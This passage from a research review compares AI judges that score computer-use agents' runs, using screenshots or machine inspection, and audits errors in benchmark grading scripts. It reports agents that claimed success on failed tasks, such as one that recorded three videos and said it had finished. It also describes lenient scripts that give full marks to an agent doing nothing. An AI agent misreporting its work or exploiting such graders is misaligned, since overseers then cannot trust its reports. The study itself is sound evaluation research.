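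A judge that receives only screenshots can't make this mistake. But some judges also receive an accessibility tree, and in *AgentRewardBench*, adding the tree to the screenshot slightly lowered the precision of the GPT-4o mini judge. Conflicts between the text and the picture might partly explain the drop, although neither study tested that.

*See, Think, Act* reports that agents are especially unreliable when a switch is already in the position the user wants. If the agent clicks it anyway, it moves the switch to the wrong position. A judge that sees a click on the right switch may accept the run unless it also checks the switch's position before and after the click.

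### Following changes from one screenshot to the next

Judging a recording also requires knowing the order of events. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) gave models three shuffled screenshots from a desktop recording and asked for their original order. In 105 of the 463 items, one screenshot came from a different recording, and the model had to identify it without knowing in advance that there was one. Reviewers kept only items whose screenshots allowed a single defensible answer, so the necessary evidence was visible.

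Gemini 3.6 Flash did best on the ordinary items, ordering 65% correctly, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 57% for Claude Opus 4.8. With the task instruction added, Claude identified the unrelated screenshot in 97% of the items that contained one, but it also put the other two in the right order in only 51%. Guessing the order of two screenshots works half the time, so Claude did little better than chance once it had found the unrelated one. A judge with this weakness could recognise that every screenshot belongs to the task and still confuse the state before a correction with the state after it.

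The recordings include 106 items from tasks about hidden or lasting changes, such as saving a document, reopening it and checking the edit. The leading models scored about as well on these as on the whole set. But these items don't measure how models handle invisible state, because the reviewers had removed any item if the frames did not show its order.

*EvoGUI* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test with web pages, in which 28 models had to put three to five screenshots in order. The best, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, was right 58% of the time. The models also had to choose which of two screens came directly after a given one. Many had trouble when the wrong option was a later screen from the same task. Both options fit the workflow, so recognising a plausible sequence was not enough to choose between them.

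Desktop-Delta Bench also includes 1,550 pairs of screenshots taken just before and after a single action. Models usually recognised clicks but were much worse at identifying keyboard commands. The best model named the exact keys in only 46% of those cases. A judge without an action log would have to recognise a save shortcut from the small changes it makes on the screen, if any.

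## What judges gain from inspecting the machine

Several research teams have built judges that can query the machine after a run and compared them with judges that see only screenshots. Inspection made the judges more accurate, but the studies differ on which errors it reduced. It mainly helped judges avoid rejecting successful runs in one study and accepting failed runs in another.

### Proposing conditions and checking them

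Shi and colleagues built an inspecting judge called the Interactive Reward Agent. First, a model reads the task and the first and last screenshots and lists the conditions for completion. If the task is to export a presentation as res.png, the conditions could be that the file exists on the desktop and that it shows the right slide. For each condition in turn, the judge then states what evidence it needs, calls one tool, reads the result and decides whether to look further.

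A condition counts as met only if the judge has found explicit evidence for it. With N conditions, the score is

r = (y₁ + y₂ + … + y_N) / N

where yᵢ is 1 if condition i is met and 0 if it is not. A score above 0.8 counts as success. With up to five conditions, a single unmet one is enough to fail the run, because 4/5 is exactly 0.8. With six, the run still passes at 5/6, or 0.83. The verdict can therefore depend on how finely the model divides the task.

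The judge's tools fall into three groups. System tools run shell commands, read files and retrieve the accessibility tree. Application tools extract the contents of documents, spreadsheets and presentations. GUI tools let the judge click, type and scroll as the agent does. Under its instructions, the judge should use screenshots for anything visible, commands and files for hidden state, and the interface only as a last resort. GPT-5.5 largely followed these instructions, with shell commands making up 83% of its tool calls and GUI actions 6%. The open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B used GUI actions for half of its calls.

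### Fewer rejected successes

Shi and colleagues tested the judge on GUI-RewardBench, their collection of 321 runs by two agents, UI-TARS-1.5 and EvoCUA-8B, in ten categories of Ubuntu desktop software. The visible interface is usually enough to judge only 40 of these runs. The researchers replayed the recorded actions three times and dropped 6 of the original 327 runs, whose final state varied.

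GPT-5.5 judged 78.5% of the runs correctly when it saw only the first and last screenshots, and 86.9% when it could inspect the machine. Accuracy rose from 76.3% to 85.4% for GPT-5.4 and from 78.8% to 85.0% for Qwen3.6.

The screenshot results are surprisingly good given how few outcomes are visible. Even if GPT-5.5 judged all 40 visible cases correctly, it must also have judged about 212 of the other 281 (75%) correctly. Screenshots often contain clues to a hidden result without proving it, so a judge can guess much better than chance.

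The team also tested the judges from four earlier systems for training agents. Here are the errors of each type:

| Judge | Evidence | Failed runs accepted | Successful runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebRL | Screenshots | 0 of 150 | 170 of 171 |
| ZeroGUI | Screenshots | 28 of 150 | 76 of 171 |
| DigiRL | Screenshots | 8 of 150 | 61 of 171 |
| DistRL | Screenshots | 9 of 150 | 59 of 171 |
| Interactive Reward Agent, Qwen3.6 | Machine | 16 of 164 | 32 of 157 |
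| Interactive Reward Agent, GPT-5.4 | Machine | 8 of 157 | 39 of 164 |
| Interactive Reward Agent, GPT-5.5 | Machine | 8 of 169 | 34 of 152 |

Each of the four screenshot judges wrongly rejected more runs than it wrongly accepted. WebRL's judge, designed for web tasks, rejected almost every run. DigiRL's judge had a false positive rate of 5%, about the same as the inspecting judge with GPT-5.5, but it rejected 36% of the successful runs, while the inspecting judge rejected 22%. On these runs, invisible state seems to have led judges to reject successes more often than to accept failures. The comparison with the Interactive Reward Agent isn't exact, because the screenshot judges also use different prompts and possibly different models.

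The gains were spread across applications and clearest for the media player VLC, the mail program Thunderbird and tasks that involve several programs. In a separate test, people labelled 100 runs on newly generated tasks, and the GPT-5.5 version agreed with them on 94. It accepted none of the 71 failures but rejected 6 of the 29 successes, five of them in LibreOffice. With only 71 failures in the test, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 5%.

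### Access alone is not enough

Shi and colleagues also tried an intermediate version, in which the judge could operate the interface but had no file or command tools and no list of conditions. For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, this raised both precision and recall compared with screenshots. For Qwen3.6, precision rose but recall fell sharply. Qwen3.6, the weaker model, had trouble navigating and may have treated its failure to find the evidence as a sign that the agent had failed. Adding the other tools and the list of conditions reversed this loss, but the full version adds them together, so we can't tell from this test how much each contributed.

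In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave judges tools without an elaborate procedure. Their benchmark has 516 results from agents, including 104 runs in office software whose labels the researchers checked by hand. They replayed each office run so that the judge could work on a live machine. Tools raised the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 0.13, to 0.72 across the whole benchmark. Most of the benchmark covers web research, file systems and databases, so this average doesn't measure the gain on office work, but it suggests that a judge with tools can still make many errors.

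### Separating claims from observations

Sun and colleagues designed VeriCUA to inspect the machine before listing the requirements to check. It identifies which applications are installed, where they keep their files and how their databases are organised. If the user asked to save a note, the requirements are that the note has the right text and that the application has stored it. VeriCUA uses the folder it discovered only as a place to look, not as an additional requirement.

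After each tool call, the software around the model attaches two labels to the result. The first marks the evidence as attested (an observation) or asserted (only a claim). The second marks the source as persistent, such as a file, a database or a stored setting, or volatile, such as the current window or the clipboard. Only a persistent source can show that a program saved an edit. The model must also cite the tool call behind each finding, and the software rejects any citation that doesn't match an actual call.

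On a live machine, fixed rules turn the findings into a verdict:

- A requirement is met if one persistent, attested source confirms it.
- It is unmet if two separate checks refute it.
- Otherwise, its status is unknown.

The run succeeds if every mandatory requirement is met and fails if any is unmet. In the remaining cases, VeriCUA abstains.

One phone task required a single video, but the agent recorded three and reported that it had finished. Two simpler judges accepted the run, while VeriCUA rejected it after finding the extra videos in the phone's media store.

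The simpler judges were the baselines for the main comparison. One saw the instruction and the final screenshot and answered in one word. The other wrote a script for each task and ran it once on the machine, without looking around first. All three judges used Gemini 3 Flash, and so did the agents. The tests covered Android phone tasks (AndroidWorld), general desktop tasks (OSWorld) and scientific software (ScienceBoard). The counts below follow from the published rates, with abstentions counted as rejections:

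| Tasks | Judge | Failed runs accepted | Successful runs rejected | Published false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | Screenshot | 6 of 41 | 10 of 33 | 15.4% |
| AndroidWorld | Generated script | 8 of 41 | 5 of 33 | 16.9% |
| AndroidWorld | VeriCUA | 3 of 41 | 4 of 33 | 7.7% |
| OSWorld | Screenshot | 56 of 201 | 40 of 160 | 27.9% |
| OSWorld | Generated script | 52 of 201 | 35 of 160 | 25.9% |
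| OSWorld | VeriCUA | 28 of 201 | 46 of 160 | 13.9% |
| ScienceBoard | Screenshot | 32 of 129 | 16 of 40 | 24.8% |
| ScienceBoard | Generated script | 28 of 129 | 11 of 40 | 21.7% |
| ScienceBoard | VeriCUA | 7 of 129 | 16 of 40 | 5.4% |

VeriCUA accepted the fewest failed runs in all three environments. On OSWorld, its false positive rate was half the screenshot judge's, but it rejected slightly more successful runs. The published false positive rates for AndroidWorld don't quite match the counts implied by the other measures, and only VeriCUA's ranking is clear.

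The generated scripts could also inspect the machine, but their false positive rates were close to those of the screenshot judge. A script written without first inspecting the application may check the wrong place. Sun and colleagues attribute the scripts' weak results on ScienceBoard to this. Each script also runs only once, whereas VeriCUA can follow an inconclusive result with another check.

Changing the judge's design improved accuracy more than using a stronger model. On AndroidWorld, replacing Gemini 3 Flash with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the screenshot judge's accuracy from 78.4% to 79.7%. VeriCUA reached 90.5% with Gemini 3 Flash.

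Sun and colleagues also looked at failed runs in which the agent reported success. Across the three environments, VeriCUA rejected about 80% of these false reports, more than either baseline. The generated scripts rarely caught them on ScienceBoard.

### Runs left undecided

VeriCUA returned a verdict on 82% of the AndroidWorld runs, 78% of the OSWorld runs and 70% of the ScienceBoard runs. The published figures are detailed enough to reconstruct what happened to each group:

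| Tasks | Failed runs: accepted / rejected / undecided | Successful runs: accepted / rejected / undecided |
|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 3 / 29 / 9 | 29 / 0 / 4 |
| OSWorld | 28 / 136 / 37 | 114 / 4 / 42 |
| ScienceBoard | 7 / 85 / 37 | 24 / 3 / 13 |

VeriCUA abstained on about 42 of the 46 successful OSWorld runs counted as rejected, so it almost never labeled a successful run a failure. It probably helps that VeriCUA treats a requirement as unmet only after two separate refutations.

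Abstentions also help keep the false positive rate low. In every environment, VeriCUA's undecided failed runs outnumbered the false positives it avoided relative to the screenshot judge. On OSWorld, for example, it accepted 28 fewer failed runs but left 37 undecided. If undecided runs counted as accepted, VeriCUA's false positive rate would be 32% on OSWorld, 34% on ScienceBoard and 29% on AndroidWorld, higher than the screenshot judge's rate each time. Some of the improvement must therefore come from treating undecided runs as failures. The tables don't report how the screenshot judge scored those same runs, so the size of this effect can't be determined from them.

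Abstaining is most useful when someone can resolve the undecided runs. On OSWorld, 42 of the 79 undecided runs had succeeded, so counting them all as successes or all as failures would get about half of them wrong. If a person judged all 79 correctly, 32 errors would remain among the 361 runs. For selecting training data, though, discarding the undecided runs may be good enough.

How a system combines several verdicts also affects how often it wrongly rejects a run. Sun and colleagues ran VeriCUA several times on a set of mostly difficult AndroidWorld runs. They kept a verdict if the passes that reached one agreed, and abstained if those passes conflicted. This rule produced 2 wrong rejections, compared with about 20 for a majority vote that counted abstentions as failures. Adding one pass that could look at screenshots and image files raised the share of runs that received a verdict to 87%,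 which suggests that the file and database checks had missed something visible.

### Why different errors fell

In one of the two main studies, inspecting the machine reduced mainly false negatives on GUI-RewardBench. In the other, it reduced mainly false positives on OSWorld and ScienceBoard. Much of the difference probably comes from how the screenshot judges handled uncertain cases before they had access to the machine.

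On GUI-RewardBench, DigiRL's judge accepted 118 runs when 171 had succeeded. Because it was already strict, inspecting the machine could remove few false positives but could recover many missed successes. The screenshot judge in the VeriCUA study was more lenient, accepting 176 OSWorld runs when 160 had succeeded and 56 ScienceBoard runs when 40 had. It had to answer in one word from one screenshot and could not abstain.

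In the earlier example of 100 runs with identical records, a strict judge would reject them all and a lenient judge would accept them all. If both can now read the file, the strict judge seems to gain recall and the lenient one seems to gain precision, although they received the same new evidence.

The inspecting judges also handle uncertainty differently. The Interactive Reward Agent treats any condition it cannot verify as unmet, so the run usually falls below the 0.8 threshold and fails. VeriCUA abstains when it is unsure, and the main results count an abstention as a failure. Both rules keep false positives low but reject some successful runs, and both can make an inspecting judge look stricter than its evidence warrants.

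One comparison within the VeriCUA study holds most of these choices constant. On AndroidWorld, Sun and colleagues compared a version that could only inspect the interface with the full version, which could also read files and databases:

| Available checks | Runs decided | Successful runs accepted | Failed runs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface only | 45% | 19 of 33 | 3 of 41 |
| Interface, files and databases | 82% | 29 of 33 | 3 of 41 |

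Here, as on GUI-RewardBench, the extra evidence helped VeriCUA confirm successes but did not change the number of false positives. If a judge accepts only what it can confirm, better evidence mainly helps it recognise finished work. However, there were only three false positives among 41 failures, so the test could easily miss a modest change in the false positive rate.

The two studies also differ in their agents and tasks. GUI-RewardBench has runs by two specialised agents and emphasises invisible state, while the VeriCUA study ran Gemini 3 Flash on ordinary benchmark tasks. The VeriCUA study also used Gemini 3 Flash for its judges, so they may misread an instruction in the same way as the agent, and access to the machine would not correct that mistake. Testing every combination of several agents and several judges, with the same rule for doubtful cases, could separate these explanations.

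### Combining an inspector with a screenshot judge

Suh and colleagues use both kinds of judge to decide whether an automated program for a recurring task works. The inspecting judge gets only the task and read access to the machine. The screenshot judge uses two models. The first describes what changed between consecutive screenshots, and is not told what the program was meant to do because that could bias the description. The second compares the descriptions with the task and names the first step that went wrong. Normally, both judges must accept the run, but the inspecting judge is skipped if a preliminary check finds that the machine holds no lasting evidence of success.

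In the 16 annotated failures described earlier, the screenshot judge named the right step, or one next to it, in 9 of the 10 that were visible on screen and in none of the other 6. All 16 came from the inspecting judge's rejections, so they don't show how many failures that judge misses. The paper has no results with either judge switched off, so its results don't show how much each adds to the combined verdict.

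Across two benchmarks and two agent models, the combined judges accepted only 11% to 40% of the programs that later succeeded in all three test runs, and 6% to 31% of those that did not. The system accepts a program only if every judged run passes, usually up to five. Even if the judges accepted each good run with a probability of 80%, all five would pass only 33% of the time. The judges may therefore be more accurate on single runs than the low acceptance rates suggest.

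### The cost of looking

Inspection takes more model calls and more text than a single verdict. These are the costs per run on GUI-RewardBench:

| Model | Tokens, screenshots only | Median tokens, inspection | Mean tokens, inspection | Mean steps, inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3,050 | 14,900 | 59,500 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3,110 | 23,800 | 120,000 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.6 | 2,980 | 25,900 | about 139,100 | 8.2 |

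A typical inspection by GPT-5.5 uses about five times as many tokens (the units of text and image data that a model processes) as a screenshot verdict, but the mean is almost twenty times the screenshot figure because a few runs need long searches. GPT-5.5 gave about 27 more correct verdicts with inspection, or one for roughly every 670,000 extra tokens.

Searching a recording can take more tokens than querying the machine, because a judge with only the recording may have to examine many images to answer a question that a database query can answer in one line. VeriCUA used about 39,000 tokens and 97 seconds per run in its first AndroidWorld test, but at least 345,000 tokens per run on the OSReward recordings. The tasks differ, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

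VAGEN, the judge built by Cui and colleagues, starts with the evidence that takes the least work to check, which is the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions from which a model has removed the agent's plans. If these don't show whether the agent finished the task, VAGEN looks at earlier screenshots. It runs commands or operates the interface only if those are also inconclusive. Stopping early saves work, but if the final screenshot is convincing but misleading, VAGEN may stop before the stage that would reveal the error.

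Cui and colleagues argue that checking a task is easier than doing it. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent completed 55.9% of the OSWorld tasks in an average of 28.5 steps, while the judge was right 83.1% of the time and took 17.4 steps. On AndroidWorld, the agent completed 62.1% of the tasks and the judge was right 93.1% of the time. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the judge only has to choose between two answers. If it was judging that same agent's runs, it would have been right 55.9% of the time on OSWorld by accepting every run. The number of steps is a better comparison, and the judge took about 40% fewer on OSWorld.

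### Checking the wrong condition

According to Shi and colleagues, most of the Interactive Reward Agent's remaining errors occur because the judge has access to the right file but looks for the wrong thing in it. In the earlier Chrome case, for example, the judge accepted Standard protection.

The judge can also be stricter than the state check. One user wanted the terminal to always open in the Solarized Dark theme. The judge read the stored settings, found a dark theme with a different colour palette, and rejected the run. The state check accepted any dark theme. Another user asked for an image in the top-left corner of a slide, 4 cm wide and 3 cm high. The judge confirmed the image and its size but found it was 1 cm above the top edge of the slide. It scored the run 0.67, below the threshold, although the state check had passed it. A third task was to bold "the text" on a slide and format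 the title. The judge found one text box that was not bold and again scored the run 0.67.

In all three cases, the judge read the machine's state correctly. Whether its verdict was wrong depends on what the user meant, and the user who named Solarized Dark might well have agreed with the verdict.

VeriCUA's recall also falls as the list of requirements grows, because it must confirm every mandatory requirement before it accepts a run. If it had a 95% chance of confirming each satisfied requirement, independently of the others, it would accept about 90% of successful runs with two requirements but only 74% of those with six.

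Some tasks have no valid result for the judge to find. Suh and colleagues' sample includes a request for a "Blue" theme that GIMP doesn't have and another for a photo from a folder that contains no photos. Neither judge recognised that these tasks were impossible, and both suggested ways to complete them.

### Checks that change the machine

A judge that clicks and runs commands can alter the result it is checking. It might close a dialog the agent left open, save a document or change a setting. Shi and colleagues therefore run the state check after the judge finishes and use its outcome as the reference label.

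The reference labels gave 171 successes for the screenshot judges, but only 164 after GPT-5.4 inspected the machine, 157 after Qwen3.6 did and 152 after GPT-5.5 did. The judges' clicks may explain part of the drop, but so could small differences between replays, delayed program actions and network problems. Clicking is unlikely to be the only cause, because GPT-5.5 made by far the fewest GUI calls but had the largest drop.

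Labelling a run after the judge inspects the machine means the verdict and the label are based on nearly the same state, but it can hide damage the judge caused. If a judge breaks a finished file and then rejects the run, the state check will also mark the run as failed. A copy of the machine made before the inspection would show whether the agent had originally succeeded.

VeriCUA prevents most of these problems by allowing only a fixed set of read commands. It also compares fingerprints of the relevant stored data before and after each check. Reading the phone's clipboard still disturbs the screen, so VeriCUA does that last. Suh and colleagues' inspecting judge opens databases in read-only mode and blocks a list of commands that change the machine, but the list may be incomplete.

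Read-only access also makes it easier to check the same run several times. Restoring a virtual machine is slow, and replaying the agent's actions may lead to a different state. When Cui and colleagues want several verdicts on one run, they restrict VAGEN to reading so that all the checks can use the same machine. But this rules out some useful tests, such as restarting a program to see whether a setting survives.

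### State that the judge cannot read

Judges can inspect only what the tester lets them access. In the VeriCUA study, the judge had administrator access to the Android emulator and could read any data that the benchmark's own check could read. Cui and colleagues gave VAGEN no command or code tools on the same benchmark, because mobile systems don't normally offer them. A judge checking tasks on someone's own phone would have access closer to VAGEN's.

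Remote services are even harder to check. A judge may be able to open an order page and see whether the right book is listed, as VAGEN does in one example, but without access to the shop's database it relies on what the shop displays. If the session has expired or the judge lacks the password, it may not even see that page.

The tests largely avoid this problem. Suh et al. and Cui et al. both leave out OSWorld's Google Drive tasks, which leaves 361 of the 369 tasks. Suh et al. say they lacked the credentials. *AJ-Bench* excludes web research on subjects such as shopping and travel because prices and pages change too quickly for a repeatable test. The published gains therefore come mainly from files, settings and services that the researchers controlled.

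Even a service built for testing can change. During Suh and colleagues' experiments on OSWorld 2.0, the benchmark's developers replaced the web applications behind 39 tasks with a newer version at the same address. A judge that inspected one of these applications later could have seen a different version from the one the agent used.

Some of the information a judge needs may no longer exist after the run. Suh and colleagues give the example of a request to move a file back to where it used to be. The machine may have no record of the file's earlier location, so their inspecting judge abstains. On AndroidWorld, VeriCUA avoids some of these cases by recording the application's stored state before the agent starts. It can then tell a new video from an old one, which a judge that inspects the machine only after the run may be unable to do.

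## Errors in the labels that judges are measured against

In the earlier run about Chrome's website warnings, the inspecting judge's verdict counts as a false positive only because the state check required Enhanced protection, a level the user never named. When a state check supplies the reference label, an apparent error by the judge may be an error in the check's script.

### Repairs to OSWorld's scripts

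OSWorld's developers spent more than 400 hours checking the benchmark before its release in April 2024, but over the next 15 months they collected about 300 reports of problems. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), the developers' own account, describes two months of repairs by about ten people, who mostly changed the scripts rather than the tasks.

Some scripts accepted only one of several valid results. For example, an instruction to join two CSV files did not specify what to do with the header rows. Another asked for double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, and whether the empty line between them was also double-spaced depended on how the agent selected the text. The developers added more accepted results and made comparisons ignore harmless differences, such as a dollar sign in a price column. They had also marked some tasks as impossible because they had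 not thought of a solution. One such task was changing the background of the code editor VS Code, which can be done with an extension.

Other tasks stopped working after the release. The website speedtest.net, for instance, removed the CSV export that one task required.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed OSWorld after these repairs and still found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks. A car-rental task gives only the dates, but its script also requires the time to be noon on both days. In another task, the script checks for a price of 24.93, but Epoch AI calculated 25.27. The Funbrain task ends with the question "What should I do?" An agent that explains the solution without changing any setting has arguably answered it, but would presumably fail the check.

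Scripts can also check too little. In one task, a user finds a spreadsheet's cells too big at 260% zoom and wants to zoom out a little. The script checks only whether the zoom level has dropped, so it also passes a run that leaves the sheet at an impractical 10%.

A wrong label can make a judge look worse or better than it is:

| Script's label | What the agent did | If the judge accepts | If the judge rejects |
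|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | Finished the task | Counts as a false positive, but the judge is right | Counts as correct, but the judge is wrong |
| Pass | Did not finish the task | Counts as correct, but the judge is wrong | Counts as a false negative, but the judge is right |

### An audit of failed verdicts

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a script is wrong when it scores a run as a failure. They sampled 150 public runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures, 57 from OSWorld-Verified and 93 from the web runs in *AgentRewardBench*. They spread the sample across agents, and for OSWorld also across applications.

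Two models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, independently examined the reasoning, actions and screenshots of every run. Each model gave each run one of four labels: genuine failure, finished run that the script rejected, broken task, or unclear. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the runs without seeing the models' answers or each other's. These were all 74 runs on which the models disagreed about the label or the cause of the failure, and 30 on which they agreed. For the other 46 runs, the models' shared answer became the final label.

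| Benchmark | Failed verdicts | Genuine failures | Finished runs rejected | Broken tasks | Unclear | Share of verdicts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 47 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 16 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 122 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

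The 95% confidence interval for the overall error rate runs from 10.4% to 22.0%. The rates for single benchmarks are much less certain because the samples are small.

WebArena's scripts rejected correct answers. In one run, the agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, but the script marked the run as a failure. AssistantBench's tasks use the open web. One agent looking for a place to eat there got an error from the search engine DuckDuckGo and then a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block bots, from Google. One OSWorld task was about the battery percentage of a virtual machine that has no battery data.

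Only the 16 successful runs labeled as failures, 10.7% of the sample, clearly make a judge's correct acceptance look like a false positive. If a CAPTCHA stops the agent from finding an answer, a judge that accepts the run is still wrong.

The scripts' recall of 55.9% in *AgentRewardBench* is consistent with this. The same expert labels imply that about 14% of the runs the scripts marked as failures were actually successful.

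Dong and colleagues did not sample any runs that the scripts had passed, so their audit can't show how often scripts accept failed work.

The two models gave the same label to 92.7% of the runs (kappa 0.71). The two human groups agreed on 85.6% of their 104 runs (kappa 0.59). Agreement between a human group and a model ranged from 76% to 82% (kappa 0.19 to 0.32). These 104 runs are harder than average because they include every run on which the models disagreed.

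The auditors also differed on how many of the 104 verdicts were wrong. Claude marked 7.7% as wrong, GPT-5.5 and one human group each marked 13.5%, and the other human group marked 20.2%. The confidence interval for the overall rate accounts only for sampling error, not for this disagreement.

### Evidence on the screen that scripts miss

Dong and colleagues also tested the two models without the screenshots. GPT-5.5 then found 8 finished runs that a script had rejected, down from 14, and Claude found 6, down from 10. Agreement between the models (kappa) fell from 0.71 to 0.60.

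The screenshots therefore seem to contain evidence of success that some scripts miss and that the agent's actions and written reasoning don't provide. For example, an auditor has to see the posts to confirm the list of book recommendations, but a script that compares the answer with a stored string doesn't check them. More generally, a state check reads only the file, address or record that its author chose, so it can miss proof elsewhere that the agent finished.

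However, neither the models nor the people could open the files on the machine. If an agent made an edit but didn't save it, they could mistake the script's correct "fail" for an error. This may have happened in some of the eight OSWorld cases. It is less likely in the five WebArena cases, which concern answers that are in the recording.

### Using a model as the auditor

Sun and colleagues used VeriCUA to look for wrong labels in 814 recorded runs from AndroidWorld, OSWorld and WebArena. VeriCUA's verdict contradicted the benchmark's label on 81 of them. A model from a different family then judged those 81 runs without access to the label or VeriCUA's verdict. Its verdict matched VeriCUA's on 51 runs (63%) and the label on 20, and was inconclusive on 10. On the 57 disputed OSWorld runs, it matched VeriCUA's on 37. A second model's verdict matched VeriCUA's on 34 of the 51 runs it could decide.

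The blinded model saw only the instruction, the agent's reasoning and actions, and up to ten screenshots. VeriCUA also worked from recordings in this test. Models from different families are less likely to misread a picture in the same way, but neither model could read the machine state, so anything not visible on screen could mislead both. The 63% therefore measures how often a second model agreed with VeriCUA, and the share of labels that were actually wrong could be lower. It could also be higher, since the model was unsure about some runs.

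This audit also cannot find wrong labels that VeriCUA agreed with. A person with access to the final machine state could settle many of the flagged cases, and checking some unflagged runs would show how many errors the audit misses.

### How wrong labels inflate the false positive rate

Suppose a script labels 200 runs as failed, but the agent finished the task in 20 of them. That is 10%, close to the share that Dong and colleagues found. A good judge that accepts 5% of real failures and 90% of real successes would accept 9 of the 180 real failures and 18 of the 20 mislabelled successes. Two-thirds of its 27 apparent false positives would therefore be errors in the labels, and its measured false positive rate would be 13.5% (27 of 200), almost three times the true rate of 5%.

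If w is the share of "fail" labels that are wrong, then

measured false positive rate = (1 − w) × true false positive rate + w × recall

This assumes that the judge accepts mislabelled successes as often as other successes. It may accept them less often, since scripts tend to reject unusual solutions, and the inflation would then be smaller. With w at 10%, the formula gives:

| Judge | True false positive rate | Recall | Measured false positive rate |
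|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 100% | 10.0% |
| Good | 5% | 90% | 13.5% |
| Strict | 5% | 60% | 10.5% |
| Lenient | 30% | 90% | 36.0% |

The strict judge appears to make fewer false positives than the good one because it rejects more finished work. Both accept the same share of real failures. The wrong labels also make the good and lenient judges look more alike. The lenient judge's actual false positive rate is six times the good judge's, but its measured rate is less than three times as high.

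On live OSWorld machines, VeriCUA accepted 28 of the 201 runs that the official scripts had marked as failures, or 13.9%. Sun and colleagues report that the scripts were wrong on about 18 of those 28, though they don't explain how they determined this. If they are right, the rate falls to about 5.5%, or 10 of 183 real failures.

The same correction would also change the false positive rate of the screenshot judge, which accepted 56 of the 201 runs (28%). If those 56 included all 18 mislabelled runs, the rate would fall to 21%. If they included none, it would rise to 31%. VeriCUA would have the lower rate either way. But the correction covers only runs that VeriCUA accepted. Some runs that it rejected or left undecided may also have succeeded, and the screenshot judge may have been right to accept them.

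### Certifying labels before using them

Researchers can test a script without relying on an auditor's opinion if they know in advance what its verdict should be. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) do this for dialogue, coding and terminal tasks. They needed reliable labels to compare scripts written by AI systems, so they first tested the benchmarks' official scripts.

They start with a benchmark's reference solution, which should pass, and an empty run, which should fail. For customer-service tasks, removing one required step or changing one value gives a near-miss that should also fail. Adding a harmless step, such as an extra database lookup, gives an equivalent solution that should pass. The full procedure has five requirements:

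1. The official script accepts the reference solution.
2. It accepts some of the test cases and rejects others.
3. If the researchers delete one check from the script, at least one test case exposes the deletion.
4. The researchers examine every unexpected verdict by hand and decide whether the script or the test case is at fault.
5. Three repeated runs give the same verdicts.

They then used a label only if both the task and the individual test case were valid. On the two terminal benchmarks, they applied only requirements 1, 2 and 4.

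For the spreadsheet task, the test cases could be four files. A good script would accept a saved file with the correct formula or an equivalent one, and reject an untouched file or one with a typed number instead of the formula.

On τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, the scoring scripts for 89 of 146 tasks passed. For another 33 tasks, the script rejected an empty run but accepted at least one near-miss. For the remaining 24, the reference solution leaves the database unchanged, and in 23 of those an agent that does nothing gets full marks. No script rejected an equivalent solution.

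Zhang and colleagues also audited Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark in which agents use both graphical programs and the terminal. They confirmed errors in the grading scripts for 27 of 82 tasks by running test cases. One script gives full marks even if the agent assigns every transaction to an "unknown customer". Most of the suspected errors that survived review made the scripts too lenient.

These results don't contradict the audit of failed verdicts, because that audit could find only scripts that were too strict. They also don't show how often agents benefit from a lenient script, because most of the test cases were constructed. Zhang and colleagues note that a certified script could still be wrong about runs unlike the ones they built.

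Lenient scripts can hide a judge's false positives. Suppose the script in the earlier example also passed 10 failed runs, and the judge accepted 8 of them. The judge's actual false positive rate would then be 17 in 190, or 9%, but its measured rate would stay at 13.5% because those 8 acceptances count as correct. Correcting only the wrong "fail" labels would therefore make the judge look better than it is.

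### Which earlier results depend on scripts

The exact false positive rates in the VeriCUA study are uncertain, as are the accuracy figures that Sumyk and Kosovan calculated from the benchmarks' own success labels.

The Interactive Reward Agent's low false positive rate on GUI-RewardBench is more reliable. With GPT-5.5, the agent accepted only 8 of the 169 runs that the scripts failed. It accepted 78% of the successes, so if 20 of the 169 had been mislabelled successes, it would probably have accepted about 16 of them, twice as many as it accepted in total. The labels on the 34 successes it rejected are less certain, because a lenient script may have passed some of them by mistake.

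People supplied the labels behind the low precision of the judges in *AgentRewardBench* and the high false positive rates of the older judges that Rosset and colleagues tested, so script errors can't explain those results. Human labels can be wrong too, but when Rosset and colleagues relabelled 30 of the *AgentRewardBench* successes, their changes suggested that precision was even lower. Reviewers checked the *AgentHorizon* labels, so script errors don't affect those results either. The argument that a finished and an unfinished task can produce the same screenshot doesn't depend on labels.

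## What false positives do to scores and to training

When a benchmark relies on a judge, its score is the share of runs that the judge accepts. That share includes some failed runs and leaves out some successful ones:

reported success = recall × true success + false positive rate × (1 − true success)

The first term counts the successes that the judge accepts, and the second counts the failures that it accepts.

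On OSWorld, the final-screenshot judge that Sun and colleagues compared with VeriCUA had a recall of 75.0% and a false positive rate of 27.9%. If those rates stayed the same for every agent, the formula would give these scores:

| True success | Reported success | Accepted runs that really succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 23% |
| 30% | 42% | 54% |
| 45% | 49% | 69% |
| 70% | 61% | 86% |
| 90% | 70% | 96% |

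These figures are calculated, not measured. The 45% row is close to the results of the actual test, in which the agent succeeded on 44.3% of the tasks and the judge accepted 48.8% of the runs.

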